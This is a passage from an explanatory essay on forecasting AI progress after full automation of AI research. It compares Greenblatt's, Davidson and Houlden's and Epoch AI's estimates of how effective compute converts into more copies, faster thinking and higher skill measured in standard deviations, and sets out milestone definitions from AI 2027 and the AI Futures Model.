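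The company could instead spend its full training budget on a better model, one that would have taken four times the compute with the old methods. This table shows what happens to the cost of running each copy:

| How the company uses a fourfold gain | If the gain comes from smaller models | If training and running become equally cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Train an equally good model | Halves | Falls to a quarter |
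| Train a better model on the same hardware | Stays the same | Halves |

For a million-fold gain, the top row changes to a thousand or a million times more copies of the same quality. The bottom row changes to the full improvement in quality, with either no extra copies or a thousand times more.

### Greenblatt's exchange rate

In a June 2025 Redwood Research essay on effective compute, Greenblatt suggested that each OOM gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a quality improvement of slightly over one standard deviation of skill within a profession. Over six OOMs, the number of copies grows by a factor of 3^6, or 729, and speed by 1.25^6, or about 3.8. Greenblatt rounds these to 1,000 and 4.

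The starting point is a guess about what a company could run when it first fully automates its research:

| | At full automation | After six more OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Instances running in parallel | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed relative to a human | 50x | 200x |
| Human worker-equivalents | 1 million | 4 billion |

Without the rounding, the last figure would be 2.8 billion. The worker-equivalents reflect only quantity and speed, so the improvement in quality is additional.

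Faster thinking accounts for only a small part of the 50x. Greenblatt multiplies 3x for working all hours without getting tired, 5x for raw speed, 2x for better coordination, and 2x for varying the compute spent on each step or handing work to a cheaper, faster model. Greenblatt rounds the product, 60x, down to 50x, partly out of concern that it is too high. At 50x, an instance does a year of human work in about a week. At 200x, it takes less than two days.

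Greenblatt says the split might be achievable but doesn't claim it is the best one. The threefold growth in copies is close to what the bottom right cell of the first table implies for a tenfold gain, since the square root of ten is 3.2. The split therefore depends on most software improvements reducing the compute needed to run models as well as to train them. If the gains came only from smaller models, the company could get the same improvement in quality but would still have 20,000 instances.

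Greenblatt later clarified that the rates apply to better algorithms, not to ten times more chips. Researchers often find algorithms that cut costs or raise speed but can't improve the best model, so a company can gain some extra copies and speed while giving up almost no quality. Greenblatt estimates that a company that put all its effort into quality would increase the quality step by only 8% to 17%. The estimate mostly ignores innovations that improve quality but make each answer much more expensive.

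There are also practical reasons to want more copies. Some work benefits from many parallel workers and gains little from smarter ones, and the company would probably have cheaper, weaker models available anyway.

### How many workers at the start

Davidson and Houlden begin with almost the same amount of labour but divide it into 30 AI systems per human researcher, each thinking 30 times faster. They assume that the company runs its AI researchers on as much compute as it used for training, about 10^21 operations per second. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, and the AI is equally efficient, the company can run a million human-equivalents. That is roughly a thousand for each of the thousand or so human researchers they replace, or about 30 times 30.

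That makes 30,000 instances, equivalent to 900,000 people. At Greenblatt's rates, six OOMs would turn them into 30 million instances at 120x, or 3.6 billion worker-equivalents. But Greenblatt's instances each start about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher, while Davidson and Houlden define theirs as equal to the researchers they replace. Davidson and Houlden also expect the best researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones.

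AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. That is a twentieth of Greenblatt's 20 million, but the copies use only 6% of the company's compute. Experiments take 35% and generating training data another 20%. If the company used all its compute to run copies, it could run about 17 million. Forecasters who quote a number of copies should therefore say what share of compute the copies use.

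Even for models that already exist, the number of workers is very uncertain. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do. It starts from about 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5 and converts them into workers in two ways:

- Humans think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. This gives 80 million workers.
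- On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work. This gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI also tried the brain comparison that Davidson and Houlden use, which gave only about 100,000 workers. The highest estimate is 800 times the lowest, and Greenblatt expects six OOMs to increase the number of copies by a factor only slightly larger than that. Once a company has automated its research, it could resolve much of this uncertainty by measuring how many tokens its systems use on real projects.

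### How many copies a better model is worth

To compare the options, we need to know how many extra copies would be as useful as a given improvement in quality. Davidson and Houlden estimate this for a twofold gain in training efficiency that the company uses to train a smarter model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the improvement in quality is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, or 3.2 times as many. Studies of human productivity suggest 2.5 doublings, or 5.7 times as many. Davidson and Houlden trust the experiments more and settle on two doublings, or four times as many copies.

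If the company used the same twofold gain to cut running costs, it would get only 1.4 to 2 times as many copies, so on these estimates it would do better to improve quality.

A different calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* models the output of an AI workforce as:

output ∝ I × T^c

I is the compute used to run the models and T is the compute used to train them. The formula assumes that doubling the running compute doubles output, and that a company can replace one OOM of training compute with c OOMs of running compute without losing output. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

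If c is 1, doubling the training compute doubles the output from each unit of running compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model from the larger run has 1.4 times as many parameters, so each copy uses 1.4 times as much running compute and produces 2.8 times as much output. That is 1.5 doublings, slightly below the 1.7 from the experiments.

The trade between quality and copies typically works over only a few OOMs. Extending Davidson and Houlden's two doublings over a million-fold gain would make the better model worth a trillion times more copies, far more than the evidence supports. Using these estimates only for small steps, and describing large improvements in quality in other terms, is safer.

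Extra copies are also worth less than a headcount suggests, because researchers working in parallel duplicate work and wait for each other's results. Davidson and Houlden represent this with an exponent of 0.6:

effective research labour ∝ speed × (number of copies)^0.6

A thousand times as many copies therefore provide only 63 times as much labour, while four times the speed provides four times as much. Greenblatt's growth from one million to four billion worker-equivalents is a 4,000-fold increase, but it raises effective labour only about 250-fold (63 × 4), before any gain in quality. The company would need about ten times as many copies to match a fourfold increase in speed.

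In this model, research also depends on experiments, so multiplying effective labour by some factor speeds up progress only by the square root of that factor. Replacing each researcher with 30 copies makes software progress 2.8 times faster. Making the copies think 30 times faster speeds it up another 5.5 times, for a total speedup of about 15 times.

With an exponent of 0.4, the thousandfold increase in copies would be worth 16 times more labour, and with an exponent of 0.8, 250 times more. Forethought says in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence for the value. One commenter on the paper thought its formal presentation made guesses like this look better supported than they are. I think that worry is fair for the exponent, but the point that speed is worth more than the same multiple of copies doesn't depend on its exact value.

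### Buying quality with longer thinking

Reasoning models complicate the split. The company can raise quality without training a new model by letting its current one think for longer, but it must then run fewer copies or wait longer for each answer.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Oxford University researcher Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models to estimate how much extra thinking a given increase in reinforcement learning is worth. On AIME, a mathematics competition, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times more compute to think. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In general, ten times more reinforcement learning was worth about three times more thinking.

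Ord extends the comparison to pre-training, though less confidently. Each GPT generation used 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Earlier studies suggest that matching this increase would take about 1,000 times more thinking, or about a million times more reinforcement learning at Ord's rate.

If the company in Greenblatt's example used longer thinking to raise its models' quality by one GPT generation, every answer would take 1,000 times more compute. At the same speed, its 20 million instances would shrink back to 20,000.

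Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies spent so little on it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase between o1 and o3 might have raised the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expects most further gains from reasoning models to come from longer thinking, which the company pays for on every task.

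Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both the rate and how long the cost would last. Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts, some without numbers on the compute axis, and better algorithms can change the slopes. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), for example, a newer reinforcement-learning method improved more than twice as steeply with compute as an older one, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. The paper also found that methods plateau at different levels of performance and that some of the best at small scale are worse than others at large scale.

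The cost of long thinking also falls quickly after a model first reaches a given level. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do the same. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models. At that rate, it would take three to four years to offset a thousandfold increase in cost.

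I find Epoch AI's objection to the exact rate convincing, but the trade-off remains even when thinking takes less compute. The company can still choose between many quick workers and fewer that think for longer, and the best work will probably come from the slower ones. In Greenblatt's example, the first AI systems to match top experts cost $3,000 per hour of work, ten times as much as a human paid $300. With $15 million of compute an hour, and AI systems working four times as many hours as people, the company would have only 20,000 human-equivalents instead of a million. If efficiency then grew 50-fold in a year, the company would reach a million.

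Longer thinking also affects which models are worth training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts the compute used both to train a model and to run it, for systems that make several attempts at each problem. It finds that the best choice is a much smaller model trained on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best amount of pre-training text stays close to that rule, but it counts only training compute. It also finds that reinforcement learning should take a growing share of compute as the total rises. A company planning to run millions of copies would have good reason to follow the first approach, which makes each copy cheaper to run.

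### Spending some of the gain on shorter training runs

Training a leading model takes about three months, which is a long time if software improves several-fold every month. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a company that shortens its training runs as progress speeds up. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally smart model in half the time, provided it can spread the work over its chips.

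On Davidson's central assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If training time must also halve, the company needs a sixth doubling, which goes entirely toward shortening the run. At this rate, roughly three of the 20 doublings in a million-fold gain would go toward cutting a 100-day run to about ten days. Those three doublings amount to about one OOM, so the final model would have the quality expected from five OOMs instead of six. It would also be smaller and need less compute to run, so the company would make up for some of the loss by running extra copies.

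The delay is small if training runs have already become shorter by the time AI takes over the research. In Forethought's simple simulations, the explosion takes about three times as long if the first fully automated lab still needs 100 days for a run. Better prompting, tools and other changes that don't require a new model could reduce the delay.

### What a headcount leaves out

Converting AI systems into worker-equivalents treats them as fast people, but they can also do things that people can't. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow with more or faster compute:

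- **Input and output:** today's models can already take in several books in seconds.
- **Processing:** more compute allows faster steps or more work in parallel.
- **Memory:** a system can hold far more in working memory than a person and memorise large parts of the internet.
- **Independence from hardware:** a system can move to a better computer, perhaps while it is running.
- **Exact copying:** a developer can duplicate, pause or restore a system along with everything it has learned.
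- **Shared experience:** copies can exchange records of what they did, and similar copies can even share the updates from their training.

The last two could make large teams more productive than the exponent of 0.6 implies. A company could train one instance as a specialist and start a million copies with the same experience, whereas a human laboratory has to train each new person. But copies of one model may share its blind spots and pursue the same bad ideas. Greenblatt's 50x already includes a factor of two for better coordination, so a forecaster who uses that figure and also raises the exponent would partly double-count that advantage.

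## Measure quality against the spread of human skill

Quality is harder to picture than a thousand times more workers, or workers who think four times faster, because it has no natural unit. Greenblatt therefore measures it against the differences in skill between people. For example, we can take the gap between an ordinary programmer and the best one, and ask how many more times an AI would have to improve by that amount. Redwood Research's essay on effective compute expresses these differences as rank within a profession, as standard deviations of skill, and as the gap between a median researcher and the best.

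### Rank within a profession

Greenblatt's simplest rule is that each OOM of effective compute improves an AI's rank 20-fold. An AI as good as the 2,000th-best software engineer would become as good as the 100th-best. The rule applies from about the top quarter of a profession upwards. Twentyfold is 1.3 orders of magnitude, so six OOMs of effective compute improve rank by 7.8 orders of magnitude, which Greenblatt rounds to eight.

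Human rankings end at first place, so Greenblatt extends the scale by imagining extra Earths. An AI one order of magnitude beyond first place is as good as the best person on ten Earths. The first fully automated researchers match the tenth-best human in AI research and would rank perhaps 100th in similar fields. Reaching first place would use one of the eight orders of magnitude in AI research, leaving seven, and two in similar fields, leaving six. An AI six orders beyond first place would match the best person on a million Earths.

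### Standard deviations

Greenblatt prefers to measure skill in standard deviations (SDs), assuming that skill in a profession follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Someone one SD above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and someone two SDs above is better than 98%. Greenblatt's guess is 1.2 SDs per OOM, in addition to the extra copies and speed. In a profession of two million people, SDs correspond to these ranks:

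| SDs above the median | Equivalent person |
|---|---|
| 0 | Rank 1,000,000 |
| 1 | Rank 317,000 |
| 2 | Rank 45,500 |
| 3 | Rank 2,700 |
| 4 | Rank 63 |
| 5 | The best person, with a little to spare |
| 6 | The best person in 500 such populations |
| 7 | The best person in 400,000 such populations |

The first fully automated researchers start about half an SD below the best human in AI research (4.5 in the table) and one SD below in other fields (4). Six OOMs add 7.2 SDs, which takes them to between 11 and 12, a little over six SDs above the best human. That lead is about one SD larger than the gap between a median professional and the best one.

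Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends between seven and nine SDs without aggressive genetic engineering. An AI at 11 SDs would therefore be outside the range of possible humans, though perhaps not by a huge margin on most tasks.

### How the two scales come apart

Let x be the number of OOMs gained and p the fraction of people who are better than the AI. In the rank model, every OOM divides p by 20:

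p = p₀ × 20^(−x)

In the SD model, every OOM adds 1.2 to the AI's position z, and p is the area under the bell curve beyond z. For large z this is roughly:

p ≈ e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π))

Because z is squared, each extra SD leaves a smaller fraction of the remaining people ahead than the one before. The same gain of 1.2 SDs is therefore worth very different improvements in rank, depending on where it starts:

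| Starting point (SDs above the median) | Improvement in rank from 1.2 more SDs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11-fold |
| 1.5 | 19-fold |
| 2 | 33-fold |
| 3 | 100-fold |
| 4 | 320-fold |
| 5 | 1,000-fold |

The two models agree almost exactly for an AI at 1.5 SDs, or about the 93rd percentile, and they stay within a factor of two between one and two SDs. They diverge near the top. After six OOMs, an AI that started at 100th place reaches about 7 SDs in the rank model and about 11 in the SD model. Finding a human at 11 SDs would take more than 10^21 populations of two million.

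Greenblatt suspects that the rank model is more accurate around the level of the best humans, because AI has historically crossed that range more slowly than the SD model predicts. Above that range, the rank model seems to underestimate the speed of progress. Greenblatt thinks the best Go program we could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce its equal.

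A forecaster could measure an AI's progress by rank until it reaches first place, and by SDs after that. An AI that starts at 100th place needs about 1.5 OOMs to reach first, and the remaining 4.5 OOMs add 5.4 SDs. The SD model alone gives 6.2 SDs, so the slower climb at the top of the human range makes little difference to where the AI ends up.

### Gaps between the median and the best

The median-to-best model doesn't use OOMs. It starts from the time AI took to cross the gap between an AI company's median employee and its best few researchers. If that took two years at the ordinary pace of progress, five more years at that pace would add 2.5 gaps of the same size. If it took three years, as in the earlier example, five more years would add only 1.7.

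Greenblatt also converts the gap into SDs. In a profession of two million, the median employee of an AI company might be at 1.5 SDs and the best few researchers at 4.5, which makes the gap three SDs. The increase is then 7.5 SDs if it is 2.5 gaps, or about five SDs if it is 1.7 gaps. The first figure is close to the 7.2 from the SD model, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure because Greenblatt chose the two years only as an illustration.

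The advantage of this method is that it measures progress just below the level where the forecast begins, but nobody can apply it properly yet. A company that had fully automated its research could measure how long its systems took to surpass its own staff. Until a company has done that, forecasters have to assume a length of time.

### Where 1.2 SDs per OOM comes from

Greenblatt started with exams that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had taken, converted each model's percentile into SDs, and subtracted one from the other:

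| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 (SDs) |
|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| SAT, reading and mathematics (college admission) | 0.5 |
| GRE, quantitative (graduate school admission) | 1.0 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 |

GPT-4's average lead over GPT-3.5 on these exams is 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt puts the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 OOMs, since GPT-3.5 used about a tenth of the training compute and was probably smaller than the ideal size for that compute. That gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. But the result depends on the exam and on who else takes it. On the bar exam, OpenAI's percentiles give a lead of 2.6 SDs, but replacing GPT-4's percentile with Martinez's lower estimate cuts the lead to about 1.7. Most test-takers are students, whose spread of skill may differ from the spread within a profession. Greenblatt acknowledges mixing the two but expects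 other errors to matter more.

OpenAI's reasoning models provide a comparison at a higher level. Greenblatt found gains of about one SD from o1-preview to o1 and again from o1 to o3, both on AIME and on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and rates entrants much as chess players are rated. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar. The results fit equal gains in SDs at each step better than equal improvements in rank.

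One reader objected that the tenfold steps applied only to reinforcement learning. If o3's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pre-training, and o1's used a tenth as much, total training compute rose only 1.8-fold between them, or 0.26 OOMs. A gain of one SD over that increase is nearly four SDs per OOM. Greenblatt replied that the original figure is probably only a mild underestimate, because most of the improvement on contest problems came from reinforcement learning, so scaling both stages together would have given similar results. That is plausible for programming contests, but it also means that these results are weak evidence about skills that reinforcement learning improves less.

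The highest estimates come from human brains. The argument goes as follows:

1. People whose brains are one SD larger score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests.
2. One SD of brain size is about 12% of brain volume, so a brain ten times larger would be about 20 SDs above average.
3. At 0.3 SDs of IQ for each of those, a tenfold increase is worth about six SDs.

This estimate treats brain volume as equivalent to training compute. But under the Chinchilla rule, ten times more compute supports a model only about three times larger, which lowers the estimate to three SDs per OOM. The estimate also falls to three if the number of connections in a brain grows with the square of its size. If that growth is halfway between proportional and squared, Greenblatt gives five, though the arithmetic comes out nearer four.

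The calculation takes a pattern among people whose brains differ in size by 10 or 20% and extends it to a tenfold difference. Part of the correlation between brain size and IQ may also have other causes. Ageing shrinks the brain but also lowers IQ in other ways, and people with fewer harmful mutations may have larger and healthier brains. On the other hand, people with larger brains don't get more experience to learn from, whereas a larger AI model usually gets more data. Greenblatt gives the argument little weight but raises the estimate somewhat because of it.

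*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that the human range of IQ, from three SDs below average to three above, spans close to two OOMs of effective compute. This implies about three SDs per OOM, a similar figure reached by a different method. Greenblatt's rough reading of how fast the Go program AlphaGo Zero improved during training also gives two to four SDs per OOM.

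The language-model results alone suggest about one SD per OOM. Greenblatt later gave three reasons for a higher figure: the estimates from brains, the guess that reasoning models would have gained more if OpenAI had also scaled pre-training, and the forecast's starting point, where AI has already automated its own research, which would probably mean that returns to effective compute have been good. But Greenblatt is sympathetic to a lower figure, especially if no major new kind of algorithm appears.

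### What results since then suggest

A reader of Greenblatt's essay did the same calculation for a virology test that reports scores as percentiles of human experts. GPT-4 Turbo scored at the 43rd percentile and o3 at the 94th. Across six models, scores rose by about 0.9 SDs a year. If effective compute grew by 1 to 1.2 OOMs a year, that is 0.75 to 0.9 SDs per OOM.

Mathematics contests extend the record into 2026. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* counts how many Americans born in a given year reach each level:

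| Level | People who reach it | First AI to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for AIME | 1 in 600 | o1, 2024 |
| A place on the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 1 in 680,000 | AlphaProof, 2024 |
| An IMO gold medal | 1 in 820,000 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
| A perfect IMO score | 1 in 8 million | Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, July 2026 |

The improvement from the bottom of the table to the top is about 2.2 SDs, or about 13,000-fold in rank. Effective compute grew by two to three OOMs in that time, depending on how much of the recent acceleration we count, so the rate was between 0.7 and 1.1 SDs per OOM. For two to three OOMs, Greenblatt's rank model predicts a 400- to 8,000-fold improvement in rank, and the SD model predicts 2.4 to 3.6 SDs. The contest results fall between the two models' predictions, as Greenblatt expected for the top of the human range.

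This check is rough. The United States sends six people to the IMO regardless of how many are good enough, and most people in each birth year never try to qualify. Starting the count from AlphaProof, a specialised system, instead of o1 leaves less than half an SD of progress in two years. The scale also stops at a perfect score, so it can't measure results such as the disproof of the general Jacobian conjecture, a problem no human had solved.

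*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) provides some new evidence on the median-to-best gap. It estimates the abilities of AI models and groups of people on four separate skills. If the current trend continues, the best models will match a typical domain expert on abstract puzzles in spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028, a little over one calendar year later. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, that gap equals over two years of progress at the old pace, which is close to Greenblatt's illustration. However, four of the ten statistical runs placed the human groups differently, and the trend may not last.

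The recent results support at most about one SD per OOM, although none of them comes from AI that has automated its own research. A range of 0.7 to 1.5 SDs per OOM seems reasonable. Six OOMs would then add 4 to 9 SDs, which would put the AI 3 to 8.5 SDs above the best human.

### Whose median?

Davidson and Houlden also restate Greenblatt's six-OOM gain as three times the gap between a top expert and a median expert. Greenblatt's own figures seem to give either 1.2 or 2.5 times that gap. The difference comes mostly from the choice of median.

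In a profession of two million people, the gap from the median to the best is five SDs, so an AI six SDs above the best human is 1.2 gaps beyond them. The median employee of an AI company is much better than the median of the profession, so the gap within the company is smaller and the same improvement equals more gaps. The number of gaps also depends on whether we measure the improvement from the AI's starting point or from the best human.

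| Group that supplies the median | Position of its median (SDs) | Gap to the top (SDs) | Gaps in the full 7.2 SDs | Gaps in the 6 SDs above the best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole profession of two million | 0 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Staff of an AI company | 1.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| The top 5,400 people in the profession | 3 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

For the company, the top means the best few researchers, at 4.5 SDs. Dividing five years by two gives 2.5 gaps, and dividing 7.2 SDs by three gives nearly the same number. Davidson and Houlden's figure of three works if "expert" means someone in roughly the top 0.3% of the profession. All of these figures describe the same AI. A reader who takes "three gaps" to mean three times the distance from an ordinary programmer to the best one would imagine an AI 15 SDs above the best human instead of six.

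### Skill may not have equal steps

All this assumes that one SD represents the same amount of skill anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we have no such unit for AI. Temperature has one, because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. A person who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but nobody would say they are 50% better. IQ has the same problem. Traditional IQ tests rank people and then spread the ranks along a bell curve, so the equal steps come from the scoring method.

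This matters a great deal when a forecaster extends the scale beyond the best human. Suppose that the thing effective compute really increases is a quantity S, related to SDs by:

S = e^(z/2)

Ranking people by S or by z gives the same order. Suppose one OOM takes an AI from the median to 1.2 SDs above it, which raises S from 1 to 1.82. An AI that starts at four SDs has an S of 7.4, and six OOMs that each add 0.82 bring it to 12.3. That is five SDs, so the AI would only just match the best human. If each OOM added 1.2 SDs instead, the AI would reach about 11 SDs.

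The formula for S is arbitrary, and a different one could make the AI better than Greenblatt expects. We can't determine which formula is right from exam results near the median. Measurements closer to the top help, which is a good reason to prefer the median-to-best model. If AI took two years to climb from 1.5 to 4.5 SDs, five more years at the same pace would take it to 6.7 SDs if it improves in equal steps of S, or 12 SDs if it improves in equal steps of z. The gap is still wide, but both results are well above the best human.

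A scale built from AI benchmarks has the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses an S-shaped curve because scores usually look roughly like that, and it relaxes the assumption in an appendix. Lewis replies that the assumed curve sets the distances between models. Without it, the data mostly show the models' order. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so plotting the ranks would produce a similar graph.

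Greenblatt responds by assuming that some underlying cause of human skill is normally distributed and that effective compute keeps increasing it, even to levels no human could reach. The imaginary Earths are only an aid to intuition. This makes the model coherent, but it is still an assumption. The steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 support it slightly, because they were about equal in SDs at different skill levels, but there were only two.

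### Tests made for people

The SD model also relies on tests designed to rank humans. If a person can solve a hard chemistry problem, we can safely assume that they understand everyday situations, so examiners don't check. AI models can often solve hard problems without understanding everyday situations.

A person's Codeforces rating is useful because it predicts their results in the next contest, but a model's rating depends heavily on which contests it enters. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) calculated each model's rating separately for different kinds of contest. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 2235 in educational rounds but 1840 in combined rounds for the top two divisions. DeepSeek R1's rating ranged from 1522 to 1055. The models usually did better on problems that called for knowledge or logic, and worse on those that required an original observation.

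The rating also depends on how the developer runs the model. In OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o3 would have placed among the best human competitors, although the very best humans still solved more problems at that time. o3 produced over a thousand attempts at each problem, and OpenAI submitted up to ten of the highest-ranked. On one hard problem, only 57 of 1,162 attempts were correct, so ten chosen at random would have included a correct one 40% of the time, but with the ranking o3 solved it. Some of o3's lead in SDs therefore came from extra compute used during the contest, and the forecaster may already have allocated that compute to running more copies.

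Human scores are often weak evidence too. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* added groups of people to the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most groups had only two to four scores. On GPQA Diamond, one set of PhD-level experts scored 81% and another 70%. For the technical benchmarks, the paper based the position of top performers on two scores of 90%. A three-time IMO gold medallist earned one on a mathematics test, and the best player at guessing where photographs were taken earned the other.

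When the lab included all the benchmarks, average people ranked above experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans and were hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. The lab then dropped eight benchmarks to get a sensible order, and found that AI had passed domain experts in 2025 on the rest. A reader pointed out that domain experts still have jobs. The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests and scored lower than the leading models, but agreed that this doesn't mean AI can replace them at work.

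Its later study handles the problem better by measuring four skills separately. In August 2026 the best models were above every group of humans on scientific knowledge, roughly level with educated non-specialists on long practical tasks, and still below the experts on abstract puzzles. The researchers warn that the science tests mostly reward broad recall. They had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, so the exact positions are uncertain, but the models clearly compare better with humans on some skills than on others.

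Greenblatt expects this unevenness to continue. By the time AI matches top experts at a whole profession, it may be far better than them at some parts of the job. An average of six SDs above the best human could include some skills at 15 SDs and others at zero. A weakness might not matter much if the AI can reach the same goal another way. Greenblatt also suggests replacing human skill with any other measure that rises smoothly past the human level, such as how much algorithmic progress a researcher makes with a fixed amount of compute. For a forecast about automated AI research, that would be a better measure than an exam, and a company could start recording it before its systems surpass its staff.

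## Place the result on a ladder of milestones

Few people can picture an AI six standard deviations above the best human, so forecasters also describe milestones, such as an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff, and estimate how much progress separates each one from the next. The names of these milestones are confusing because different groups use "superintelligence" for quite different systems, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland redefined one of their own milestones between two forecasts published eight months apart.

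The earlier forecast is the April 2025 takeoff supplement to AI 2027. The later one is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, a simulation released in December 2025. Both rely on the idea of research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

| Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Superhuman coder (SC): on 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the best human coder | Automated coder (AC): on 5% of the compute, AI systems alone are as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI |
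| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the whole job of the best human researcher, with the same 30-fold advantages in speed and number | Has as much research taste as a staff on which everyone matches the best researcher, on 1% of the compute, and is also an AC |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Is two median-to-best gaps above the company's best researcher, with the same 30-fold advantages | Is two gaps above the company's best researcher, on the same compute as a SAR |
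| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Not included | Is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Is two gaps above the best professional at every cognitive task, with the gap taken across the whole field | Is two gaps above the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The April forecast measures the gaps in logarithms. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, a SIAR's work is worth 16 times the best researcher's. The December model uses SDs above the median, written s, and measures them against endless imaginary researchers drawn from whatever process produced the company's staff, much like Greenblatt's extra Earths. An AI becomes a SIAR when:

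s(SIAR) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median))

An automated coder is a much weaker system than a superhuman coder. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland says that a company should find an automated coder as valuable as its present human coders working without AI. It should find a superhuman coder as valuable as 30 copies of each of those humans, all working 30 times faster. The bar for a SAR fell in the same way, so a forecaster can't directly compare the two forecasts' dates for it.

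The December model also includes tests for the two general milestones. A TED-AI with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any 10% of these jobs at once with half of the country's AI compute, but it needn't do them all at the same time. An ASI could do the same jobs at a level two gaps above the best human.

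### Company, profession or organisation

By Greenblatt's figures, the best human is about three SDs above the median within an AI company and about five above it in a profession of two million. A SIAR must be above the best human by twice the first gap, or about six SDs, and an ASI by twice the second, or about ten. An AI eight SDs above the best human would therefore easily be a SIAR, but it would fall well short of ASI even if it were that good at everything.

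Professions also differ in size and in how carefully they select their members. The December model therefore defines the "median professional" as the median person there would be if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the job. This makes the standard the same for every job, but it also raises that standard, because the best member of a larger group is further from the median. With 50 million members, the gap would be about 5.5 SDs instead of five.

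In a report for Google DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people across a very broad range of tasks. Organisations benefit from numbers and specialisation as well as from the skill of their best members, so running more copies of an AI system or running it faster counts towards this milestone, even though neither adds to a gap in skill. They list collectives of AI systems as one of four routes to superintelligence.

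By that standard, superintelligence could arrive very early. In Greenblatt's example, a company that has just automated its research has the equivalent of a million top AI researchers. If its AI systems were nearly as good at other kinds of work, together they might already outperform any large organisation. They would still be 11 standard deviations short of ASI as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it.

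Google DeepMind's scale also has a theoretical top, called Universal AI. It comes from a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the report's authors:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, anything from a simple game to a simulated world. V is the average reward the agent earns there, and K is the length of the shortest program that could simulate the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler ones given more weight. Universal AI is the agent with the highest possible Υ. No real computer could run it, and nobody can calculate Υ exactly for a real system. Under this definition the scale has a top, but a forecaster can't use it to work out how many OOMs separate a person from a company of 10,000 people.

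### Years of human work between the milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland's first method was to imagine a company that has built one milestone but can't use it for research. Its human staff have to reach the next one by themselves, with no new colleagues and no new hardware. AI 2027 gives these estimates of how long they would take:

| Step | Median (years) | 80% range (years) |
|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 1.5 to 10 |
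| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 2.3 to 380 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 |

For the first step, they considered four possibilities:

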